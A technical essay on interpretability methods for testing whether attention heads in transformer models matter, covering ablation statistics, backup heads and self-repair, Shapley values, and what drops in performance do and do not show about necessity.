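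A gain defined in this way will usually be positive even if no head matters. MATH500 has 38 counting and probability problems. Suppose 12 of them are borderline, so that any small change to the model decides them like coin tosses, and removing a head has no other effect. Each altered model then gets six of the 12 right on average. Nguyen and colleagues removed 48 heads from this model, one at a time, and the best of 48 altered models will usually get nine or ten right, which looks like a gain of 8 to 11 percentage points. The reported gain is somewhat larger if it means percentage points, but it is also the most striking one across several subjects and models.

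Their results for one layer of the same model illustrate how a gain can come from picking the best result or from a starting score that was low by chance. Removing head 9 in layer 21 raised accuracy on counting and probability from 63 to 82 percent, but lowered it on precalculus from 66 to 59. Over all 500 problems, the gain was about one point. In geometry, removing heads one at a time raised the score for 11 of the layer's 12 heads and left it unchanged for the other. The average score with one head removed was about 55 percent, against 49 for the intact model. Perhaps the intact model scored low by chance on these 41 problems, or almost any disturbance helps. Either way, the gain is not evidence about a particular head, and it would be fairer to compare the result of removing each head with the average for the others.

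To check a single gain, a researcher can count the problems whose outcome changed. If removing the head has no real effect, each change is equally likely to be a new right answer or a new error. Six new right answers and no new errors would then have a probability of 1 in 64. That is below 0.05 for a head chosen in advance, but after a search through 48 heads the corrected p-value is 0.75. Ten new right answers with no new errors would be needed to bring it below 0.05. As with drops, it is better to choose the head on one set of problems and measure the gain on another. Running the intact model several times with small changes to the prompt would also show how much its score varies when no head is removed.

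Nguyen and colleagues did test their main method, SPRINT, on new problems. They trained it to pick which head to remove for each question, using 1,500 training problems from each dataset. For nearly every number of attempts, it solved more test problems than a random choice among heads that had done well in training. This is better evidence that some removals help with some questions, but it doesn't confirm the gains for individual heads.

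Even a real gain from removing heads may depend on how success is measured. In *Thinking Sparks!*, researchers ran Qwen3-8B with its explicit reasoning turned off and removed heads active only in that mode. The AIME 2024 score rose from 30.0 to 36.6 percent. But the advantage disappeared when the model had more than a couple of attempts at each problem, and with many attempts the intact model solved slightly more.

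Negative drops should stay in the average, whatever their cause. Rounding them up to zero turns pure noise with standard deviation $s$ into an average loss of about $0.4s$, so heads that do nothing will appear to matter a little.

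## Why removing a useful head may cost nothing

A near-zero drop in performance can be as misleading as a large one. A head may contribute to a task even if removing it barely changes performance, because other heads perform the same function or compensate for its absence.

In 2019, Michel and colleagues took their main model, an English-to-French translator, and switched off each of its encoder's 96 attention heads in turn. The BLEU score changed significantly in only 8 cases, and in half of those it went up. The largest drop was just 0.53 points, from 36.05.

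*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* also reports tests that kept only the best head in a single layer. In the translation model, most layers still worked well with one head, but making this cut in the last layer of the attention that links the French output to the English input lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points. In BERT, no such cut lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

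These results don't simply add up, or the models would hardly need their heads at all. Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the whole model, starting with those they estimated to be least important. Performance held until about 20 percent of the translation model's heads were gone, or 40 percent of BERT's, and then fell sharply, so some heads that look useless when removed alone must be useful together.

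This surplus seems to develop during training. When heads were removed from a smaller translation model after the first two passes through the data, its performance fell in proportion to the share removed. From the tenth pass on, up to 40 percent of the heads could be removed while the model kept 85 to 90 percent of its score. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a much simpler model in which all the heads first learn the same signal and then diverge, with some remaining redundant.

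Later work on larger models has found that removing certain single heads severely damages the model. For example, removing head 29 in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B hurt performance on every kind of task in the previous section. This work has also found cases where later parts of the model make up for much of what a removed head or layer contributed.

### Duplicate, additive and backup heads

Suppose a model answers correctly whenever a margin is above zero, and the margin is −2 when two heads are off. The two heads could together raise the margin above zero in several ways.

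- Duplicate heads both write the same signal, and a later step adds 4 to the margin if it finds the signal at all. A second copy changes nothing.
- Additive heads each add 3 to the margin. One is enough for a right answer, so together they do more than the task needs.
- With a backup, the first head adds 4. The second adds nothing while the first is working, and 3 when the first is off.

| Heads off | Margin, duplicates | Margin, additive | Margin, backup |
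|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In every column, the answer stays correct when either head is removed and becomes wrong when both are, so accuracy can't be used to distinguish the columns. Removing either additive head lowers the margin by 3 points, but removing a duplicate or the backup head leaves it unchanged. To tell a duplicate from a backup, a researcher has to check whether the second head's output changes when the first is off, because only a backup's does.

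### Induction heads that add up

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) give a clear example of additive heads in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained a small transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each input shows two handwritten characters, each with a label, then repeats one of the characters, and the model has to give that character's label. The labels change at random between inputs, so the model must read them from the input instead of memorising them. The model reached 99.99 percent accuracy.

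All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other head barely lowered it. Singh and colleagues then kept one second-layer head at a time and switched off the other seven. Head 3 alone reached 98 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing between the two labels shown. Several other heads also did well alone, and those with stronger induction patterns generally did better.

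Removing a head leaves the others in its layer unchanged, so none of these heads can be a backup for another. The only step after the second layer turns the final state into an answer, so the heads' contributions add together, apart from the effect of normalisation. Seven weaker heads together contributed about as much as Head 3.

The extra heads may be a by-product of learning quickly. When Singh and colleagues trained the model from scratch with only one working head in the second layer, it still learned the task almost perfectly, whichever head they kept, but took longer. They warn that relying only on removals can lead researchers to dismiss a working part of a network.

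Three heads in their first layer come closer to being duplicates. All three attend to the previous item in the input, which induction heads need, and any one of them was enough to lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Perfect duplicates are probably rare, though. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, doubt that training would favour them, but point out that heads can look redundant on a narrow task even if they would behave differently across the full range of text.

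### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about Mary and John. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56 in favour of the right one. Three "name-mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. To check whether they had missed other heads that did the same job, the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

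Other heads now supplied the name. Wang and colleagues labelled the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name movers". Only four of them closely resemble name movers in the intact model. Two copy both names equally, and the other two favour the giver's name, which is the wrong answer.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal of the name movers on their own prompts, and the difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups already contributed 0.57 to the difference directly before the removal, and this rose to 1.68 afterward. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

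The rise in the backups' output might not be what preserves the answer, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their normal outputs. This caused a further drop of 0.57 points, which is good evidence that the backups' response matters. The drop is only about half of the 1.11-point rise, so other components presumably adjusted in turn.

These heads are called "backup" heads because of their role in one task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that the same heads move names by default in some other texts.

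### Self-repair in larger models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar response in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The experiments used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's answer, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally suppress that answer, suppressed it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these responses restored about 70 percent of what the answer had lost.

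Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout, but McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without it, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would give networks with backups an advantage.

Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They worked with logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the right token's logit, leaving aside anything it does through later components. If $\Delta\ell$ is the change in that logit after removal and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then

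$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\ell - \Delta D.$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair for many later heads across models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The repair was rarely complete on average, and it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the rest of the model overcorrected, and the right answer became more likely than before. For some heads with a large direct effect, the size of that effect on a given token hardly predicted what removing the head would do.

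### Repair without a replacement

Part of this repair needs no other head. Before a transformer produces its logits, it divides the final state by a number $S$ that grows with the state's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the state, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything else counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model with nothing after it but this step, and with direct effect $D$, the right token's logit $\ell$ changes by

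$$\Delta\ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell - \frac{S}{S'}\,D.$$

Suppose $\ell$ is 10, $D$ is 0.5, and $S$ is 2 percent larger than $S'$. The change is then $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$ rather than −0.5, so rescaling alone offsets more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where each head mattered most, normalisation made up for around 30 percent of the head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat the figure as a rough indication. (Their list of findings calls it a share of the self-repair, but the calculation divides by the direct effect.) For one head in Pythia-160M, how often the state shrank on these tokens also depended on the replacement value: 91 percent of the time with resampling, 99 percent with the mean and 100 percent with zero. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero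 ablation.

Removing a head may also have little effect because later components were already counteracting it. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit, and a later component reacts by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the reaction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the head's work. This drop accurately measures the combined effect of the head and the reaction to it, but not the head's direct contribution.

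GPT-2 small has two such opposing heads, which suppress names that the model is about to repeat. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes to them 39 percent of the self-repair that follows the removal of the name movers, and finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracks the suppression in Pythia-410M as ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, are removed one after another. The suppression has almost vanished by the tenth, so a further drop in it would offset little of the effect of removing more heads.

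In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that lifted opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. They reduced the true-or-false signal in these neurons in steps, through neutral to its opposite, and measured how the contributions of 81 later components changed.

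Of the 81 components, 68 changed reliably and roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction. Straight lines fitted at three settings also predicted the settings in between fairly well. A backup that switches on only when the signal is lost should instead stay flat and then rise. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the same pattern, all changing in the opposite direction to the signal.

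This is strong evidence that repair can be gradual. It is weaker evidence that the repairing components were contributing against the right answer beforehand, because a component that contributes more to the right answer as the signal fades would also produce a sloping line. GPT-2's backups together had a positive direct contribution before Gong and colleagues removed anything. The larger models were also tested on only one task, and their main components were neurons, not attention heads.

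### Removing heads together

The obvious remedy is to switch off a group of heads that seem to do the same job. This takes only one run per group, but the group has to include the right heads. The three name movers in GPT-2 were a sensible group, but removing them reduced performance by only 5 percent. Removing a very large group risks damaging the model more generally.

Removing pairs gives a way to find heads that depend on each other. If $d_i$ is the drop from removing head $i$, and $d_{ij}$ the drop from removing heads $i$ and $j$ together, their interaction is

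$$I_{ij} = d_{ij} - d_i - d_j.$$

For the margins in the example, the interaction is 4 for the duplicates, 3 for the backup pair and 0 for the additive heads. If measured by accuracy, it would be 1 in all three cases, because removing both heads makes a correct answer wrong and removing either one alone does not. An interaction measured by accuracy may therefore come from the threshold for a correct answer rather than from the heads.

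Removing every possible pair of heads would take 10,296 tests in GPT-2 small and 523,776 in a model with 1,024 heads. Even then, the tests can miss useful heads, because if three heads do the same job, removing any two leaves one that still does it.

Gong and colleagues avoid searching all pairs of heads by starting from a set of heads the researcher already knows about. They measure the effect of removing each other head with the known set on and again with it off, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the backup example, removing the second head has no effect while the first is on but lowers the score by 3 points while the first is off. With the three name movers as the known set, GPT-2 small has 141 candidates, so the method takes 284 evaluations, two for each candidate and two baselines that all candidates share.

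This ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best standard score that Gong and colleagues computed on the intact model did so 67 percent of the time. They also prove that any score of that kind can be identical for a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head. When they started from other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the ranking's success rate fell from 94 percent to about 40 percent. The method was therefore identifying heads linked to the name movers, not just heads that matter in a damaged model.

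The ranking has performed less well elsewhere. Across 12 tests on four kinds of head, it agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads did more to complete an account of induction than adding random heads, and in five of the eight it did more than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads.

### Freezing what comes later

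A researcher can also stop later components from reacting to a head's removal by recording their outputs in the intact model and replaying them while the head is off. This removes only the head's direct effect, and later components cannot compensate for the loss. The method takes little extra compute, but it misses everything a head does through later components. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers had large effects, even though those layers had almost no direct effect. The first half of an induction circuit would also appear unimportant by this measure.

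Gong and colleagues froze only the suspected backups, which keeps the other routes open. When they instead froze only the normalisation, the figure rose from 94 to 98 percent, so rescaling had been adding noise to the search for backups, not creating the result.

The next table shows the results of applying these methods to the first head in each toy example. "Frozen" means the second head keeps the output it had in the intact model.

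| Drop in margin from removing the first head | Duplicates | Additive | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second head free to respond | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Second head frozen | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Second head already off | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Freezing the other heads' outputs reveals the full value of a head that has a backup, because the backup can't compensate when the head is removed. Freezing doesn't help with duplicate heads, because removing one doesn't change the other's output anyway. Their value becomes measurable only when both are removed.

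### Averaging over many subsets

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid having to choose one group. Start with every head off, switch the heads on one at a time, and credit each head with the improvement it brings. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is performance with only the heads in $S$ switched on, head $h$ gets

$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{H!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v\big(P_{\pi,h} \cup \{h\}\big) - v\big(P_{\pi,h}\big) \Big],$$

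where $\pi$ runs over the $H!$ orders and $P_{\pi,h}$ is the set of heads that come before $h$.

Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough for the task. Removing just one leaves performance at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0.

| Order of switching on | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values give credit to both heads, since either can do the work, and they add up to the full performance. However, they would be the same if the task needed both heads at once. The head added second would then get all the credit in each order, which again averages to 0.5 per head. A test of necessity has to separate these two cases, and removing one head at a time does so, because performance drops by 0 when either head is enough and by 1 when the task needs both. It makes sense to report both the Shapley values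 and the drops from single removals.

Computing exact values for a whole model is infeasible, because 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Sampling 1,000 random orders would still take about 144,000 evaluations, most of them on badly damaged models. In a random order, about four fifths of the comparisons happen with more than 20 percent of the heads off, the point at which Michel and colleagues' translation model began to fail.

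Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, uses a cheaper score inspired by Shapley values on GPT-2 and two other models. It doesn't measure performance. For each of 500 mathematics problems, Bouchaffra recorded which positions a head attended to most, and then scored head $i$ by

$$\phi_i = H_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} I(i;j).$$

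Here $H_i$ is the entropy of those positions, a measure of how much they vary between problems, and $I(i;j)$ is the information that heads $i$ and $j$ share. In GPT-2, removing the lowest-scoring 20 percent of heads in each layer raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same number of heads at random raised it to about 38.0. When 12 percent of the heads or fewer were removed, random removal sometimes did better.

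The score seems to find heads that are safer to remove, but it is a poor guide to redundancy. A true Shapley value for joint entropy would subtract the information that heads share, because two heads that duplicate each other contribute less together than the sum of what each contributes alone. This formula adds the shared information instead, so a head gets a higher importance score when it has a duplicate.

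The estimates of shared information are doubtful as well. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads scored about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of problems. Bouchaffra takes this as a sign of high redundancy, but the calculation gives the same result whenever each problem produces a different sequence of positions, even for unrelated heads. Low scores may simply come from heads whose attention hardly varies from problem to problem.

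### When to call a head dispensable

If removing one head doesn't measurably lower performance, and the measurement is precise enough to rule out a meaningful drop, the rest of the model can perform about as well without it on the tested examples. The head counts as dispensable for the task only if removing it also makes no difference under the following conditions.

1. The measure is the log-probability or the logit difference. Accuracy can hide the loss of one additive head among several.
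2. Likely duplicates are already off. These include heads with similar attention patterns or outputs, and the different working sets that repeated fits of learned gates turn up can suggest more.
3. The heads known to matter most for the task are already off. The head may be a backup for them.
4. The heads that become more important once this one is off are held at their normal outputs, with the normalisation frozen too. Otherwise they may be covering for it.

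When other heads are off, removing almost any further head may do some harm. A performance drop in the second or third test therefore counts only if it is larger than the drop from removing random heads in the same layer under the same conditions. A head that fails any of the four tests is replaceable but not idle. Whether a replaceable part can still be necessary is a separate question.

Passing all four is strong evidence, though not proof, since nobody can try every group. Wang and colleagues checked their account of GPT-2 by removing random groups of heads and whole classes of heads, and it held up well. A search for the worst groups then found one for which the account was wrong by 3.09 points, out of a logit difference of 3.56. Researchers who claim that a head is dispensable should therefore list the groups of heads that were turned off when they tested it.

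## What a drop in performance shows about necessity

If switching off the target heads lowers performance clearly more than switching off the comparison set, the result supports the narrow claim that the model does worse without these heads than without comparable ones. This claim covers only the data tested and the replacement used for the heads' outputs, with all the other weights fixed. Calling the heads "necessary" is a stronger claim, because it strictly means that the model never succeeds without them.

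### Most drops are partial

Let $s$ be the intact model's score, $s_{\text{off}}$ its score with the heads off, and $c$ the score from guessing. The share of the model's performance above guessing that disappears is

$$L = \frac{s - s_{\text{off}}}{s - c}.$$

Strictly necessary heads would give a value of 1, or 100 percent. The table gives this value for three results from earlier sections, one from Madasu and colleagues and two from Bair and colleagues.

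| Heads off | Test | Intact | Heads off | Guessing | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten high-scoring heads in CLIP ViT-B-16-OpenAI | CIFAR-100 | 68.2% | 51.7% | 1% | 25% |
| Five mathematics heads in Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 24.8% | about 0% | 62% |
| Head 14 in layer 0 of Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 60.4% | 23.7% | 25% | 104% |

Only the last removal reduces the model's performance to chance. The CLIP heads that Madasu and colleagues call "essential" account for a quarter of the model's performance on this dataset.

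Removing a whole circuit, meaning a set of components and connections thought to perform a task, can cause a near-total loss of performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0.0 percent in 69 of 75 cases and to 0.44 percent in the other six. But this can happen because the circuit includes parts that every task depends on, so researchers still need a comparison set even when the loss is total.

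Papers also differ widely in what they call "necessary". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses the word only for components whose mean ablation reduces the model's preference for the correct verb form to nearly zero. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, subtract the accuracy without the circuit from the accuracy without a random set of the same size and mix of components, then divide by the intact model's accuracy. They count any positive result as evidence that the circuit matters. If accuracy is 80 percent for the intact model, 70 without the random set and 60 without the circuit, the circuit's "necessity" is 0.125, although the model still gets most answers right without the circuit.

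A claim of necessity is clearer if it includes the size of the loss. For the CLIP result, one could write that the model relies on these heads for a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on CIFAR-100, and give the figure for comparable heads. "Partly necessary" suits heads whose removal does more damage than removing comparable heads but leaves the model well above chance. If removing the heads reduces performance to chance, while removing comparable sets leaves most of it intact, "necessary under zero ablation" is fair. Calling the heads "necessary" without that qualifier would require the same result when their outputs are replaced with other values, including the constant that does the least harm.

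### A truth table for two heads

Take two heads, A and B, in a model whose other parts work normally. The table gives the model's answer under four simple arrangements.

| A | B | Both needed | Either is enough | Only A counts | Only B counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right | right | right | right |
| off | on | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| on | off | wrong | right | right | wrong |
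| off | off | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Head A is** | | necessary, not sufficient | sufficient, not necessary | both | neither |

Switching off A alone tests whether A is necessary, and switching off B alone tests whether A is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* stresses that neither result determines the other.

If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, each is replaceable and neither is necessary by itself. The pair is still necessary, because the model gets the answer wrong when both are off.

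### When each of two causes would have been enough

Philosophers call this arrangement overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it. If an effect would not have happened without its cause, then neither throw caused the bottle to break, which is hard to accept. Removing heads one at a time relies on the same definition of a cause, so it identifies neither head as one.

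Backup heads differ slightly from true overdetermination, and Mueller compares them to the case where Suzy's rock arrives first. A search for backups can start from the main head, but with true overdetermination there may be no known head to start from.

Overdetermination can arise when a later component responds strongly to either of two signals and hardly more to both together. In Mueller's example, one component detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both raise the activity of a third that predicts country names. The two detectors look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts would show that they do different jobs.

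It isn't clear how common this is. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, which leaves each of them with a measurable share. The following year, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, reported likely cases in GPT-2 small. They searched for important connections between components in two ways:

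- They put activity from an altered prompt into a normal run and noted which connections damaged the answer. This finds every input to a component that needs all of them, but it can miss inputs when any one is enough.
- They put activity from a normal run into an altered one and noted which connections restored the answer. This finds all the inputs when any one is enough, but it can miss them when the component needs all of them.

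Connections found only in the second search were the candidates for overdetermination. Removing one of them changed the model's output very little, but this is weak confirmation, since the researchers had picked these connections because removal missed them. Better evidence comes from the sentences about Mary and John, where Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles of many heads. The two searches did not use these roles. A component's inputs came almost exclusively from components with the same role when any one input was enough, and usually from components with different roles when it needed them all.

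Chen and colleagues then combined the searches. Removing the resulting circuits lowered performance more than removing same-sized circuits found by the first search alone, which suggests that the usual method had been leaving alternatives in place.

### Keeping or restoring only the target heads

The strictest test of whether a set of heads is sufficient is to switch off all the heads outside it and see whether the model still performs well. This is a demanding test for a few heads in a large model, because it also removes whatever the model needs to process text at all.

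In a gentler version, often called knock-in, the researcher runs the model on an input that doesn't produce the behaviour, inserts the target heads' outputs from a run that does, and checks whether the behaviour appears. If it does, the inserted outputs are enough to produce it, but they may depend on the work of earlier components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by producing "Prize". Removing either one prevents the correct answer. In a prompt of random words, inserting the neuron's normal output is enough to produce "Prize", but only because that output already reflects the head's work. Inserting the head's output alone doesn't produce "Prize", because "Peace" is missing.

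Saha Roy ran both kinds of test on the heads that decide diagnosis codes in Qwen3-14B. For the knock-in, Saha Roy inserted the heads' outputs from one patient's notes into another's, at a point where the model was writing a different code. The inserted outputs had to overcome a median preference of 8.7 nats for a different first letter. In the table, the removal columns give the share of the model's preference for its original first letter that disappears. The insertion columns give how much of the original choice returns, as a share of what inserting all 1,600 heads' outputs would restore.

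| Number of heads | Removal, highest-ranked | Removal, lowest-ranked | Insertion, highest-ranked | Insertion, lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | −0.15 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 0.62 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.28 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.89 | 0.86 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 1.57 | 0.96 | −0.33 |

Insertion completely separates the top 100 heads from the bottom 100, while removal hardly separates them. Inserting the top 100 restores nearly the whole choice, and inserting the bottom 100 pushes the model further away from it. Random sets never restored more than 0.09. Heads that do general processing can be necessary for a decision, but inserting their output while the model reads another patient's notes doesn't transfer the decision.

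The two measures can also differ for the highest-ranked heads. For the later characters of a code, removing the top eight destroys 0.78 of the preference, but inserting them restores only 0.48. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a much wider gap in the opposite direction in models that take both images and text. In one of its tests, restoring selected parts of the internal state in a run with a plain grey image recovered about 85 percent of the answers, but those parts were both necessary and sufficient in only 15 percent of the examples. So in roughly 70 percent, they were sufficient for the right answer but not necessary.

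### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into formal tests. Three of them are strict.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit on its own and the full model should each outscore the other about half the time, give or take ten percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores that remain should have no statistical relation to the intact model's scores on the same examples.
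- **Minimality:** removing any one connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers have added to it at random.

The tests covered six known circuits. Two were synthetic, built by hand into a small transformer, so the right answer was known for certain. Researchers had found the other four in trained models, two of them in GPT-2 small.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
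|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (small transformer) | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing code documentation (small transformer) | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |

The independence test comes closest to testing strict necessity, but passing it still leaves some doubt. A damaged model that kept the same good score on every example would also pass, because a constant score is independent of any other variable. The test could also miss a real relation, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often that would happen.

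Their test of "partial necessity" is closer to the comparisons in soft pruning. A circuit passes if removing it does more damage than removing at least 90 percent of random circuits of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random ones came from the rest of the model. When the random ones could include parts of the discovered circuit, the code-documentation circuit failed and the other three passed.

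A follow-up with larger random circuits replaced the model's activity with activity from a similar prompt in which key words were changed. For both GPT-2 tasks, replacing the entire model's activity did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. Perhaps a fully replaced model gives a coherent answer to the other prompt, while a partly replaced one mixes the two prompts. The effect disappeared when the replacement was zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

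Passing the looser test also doesn't show that each member of a set is necessary. In the circuit for choosing a later year, about half of the connections could be removed without making the circuit a worse match for the full model. In the Mary and John circuit, about 20 percent could be.

Passing the test also doesn't rule out a rival claim that a mostly different set of heads is necessary. In Li and Subramani's experiments, removing a circuit usually hurt performance more than removing random components. Yet two automatic search methods found different circuits for the same task. On average, only 23 percent of the components that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

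### Necessary for the model or for the task

A soft-pruning test examines whether one trained model needs certain heads, not whether the task requires them. An experiment from 2020 shows how much the two can differ.

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, trained BERT on nine language tasks. For each task, they masked the least important heads and feed-forward networks for as long as the model kept 90 percent of its score. The remaining components formed a "good" subnetwork. They then built a "bad" subnetwork of the same size from all the masked components, plus some randomly chosen from the good one. Finally, they reset the bad subnetwork's weights to their values before the task training and trained it on the task again.

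The retrained bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 over the nine tasks. Two networks of an older type averaged 0.66 and 0.68, and always giving the most common answer scored 0.42. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the bad subnetwork scored 0.80, well above the 0.68 of the best older network. Bad subnetworks generally scored lower than good ones, but random subnetworks did about as well as the good ones on most tasks after retraining.

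So the parts that a trained BERT relied on most were largely unnecessary for learning the tasks. The experiment probably overstates this, since the good subnetworks usually made up more than half of the model, and the bad ones had to include some of their parts. The tasks may also be easy, since a BERT with random weights, pruned to the same size and then trained, still averaged 0.52.

The good subnetworks also changed from one training run to the next. Across five runs that differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer, agreement on which heads survived was between 0.15 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prasanna and colleagues found that most heads had similarly low importance scores, which meant that many of them could be pruned with about equal success. A head may be necessary to a finished model only because training happened to make the model rely on it.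 Singh and colleagues' small transformer also suggests this, since it could learn its task with any one of its eight second-layer heads.

### A drop does not say what a head computes

In the "Nobel Peace" example, the attention head only copies a word to the next position, but the model can no longer produce the answer without it. The drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the head stores facts about prizes. Heads can also matter because they direct information to the right place or keep the running state in a form that later layers can use.

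Some heads seem to be of this general kind. Li and Subramani looked for circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, including three attention heads, belonged to all six circuits. One of these heads attends 7.9 times as much to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt, so it is unlikely to be doing addition.

Huang notes that claiming the five copying heads in GPT-2 "compute induction" would take further evidence, such as how their effect depends on the input. Saha Roy collected some evidence of that kind. One of the heads that help choose a code's first letter attends to the entries in the code list that begin with that letter. Blocking its attention to those entries removed 70 percent of its effect, while blocking a matched set of other positions removed none, which ties the head's effect to the entries it attends to.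 A different head attends to earlier mentions of a similar code, and blocking that attention removed its whole effect. The study doesn't settle whether this head compares the two codes. When Saha Roy edited the earlier mention out of the text, the model's preference weakened by about the same amount whether a filler or another code replaced it, so the edit may simply have disrupted the text.

### Lesions and the "Donkey Kong transistor"

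Neuroscientists have long inferred what a part of the brain does from what an animal or patient loses when that part is damaged. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this reasoning on the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three video games would still start.

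Of the chip's 3,510 transistors, removing any one of 1,565 had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when removed, so by the usual logic of lesion studies there is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, and one game happens to need an operation that the others don't.

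The same mistake is easy to make with attention heads, since a head that matters for arithmetic and not for translation may perform some small operation that only the arithmetic prompts require. Double dissociations don't rule this out, because transistors could produce them too.

However, Jonas and Kording also say that their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. This is hard to arrange in a brain, but researchers can give a language model any prompt. They can write thousands of prompts that differ in one respect and measure small changes in probability, which are far more informative than whether a game starts.

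Removal is also more useful for testing an idea than for producing one. Suppose an engineer suspects that a certain transistor handles the carried digit in addition. If so, removing it should make sums that need a carry come out wrong and leave all other sums right. This test could easily prove the engineer mistaken, so finding such a surprising pattern of errors would strongly support the idea. If the engineer had instead found the transistor by removing each one on the chip in turn, the result would show only that a game stops without it.

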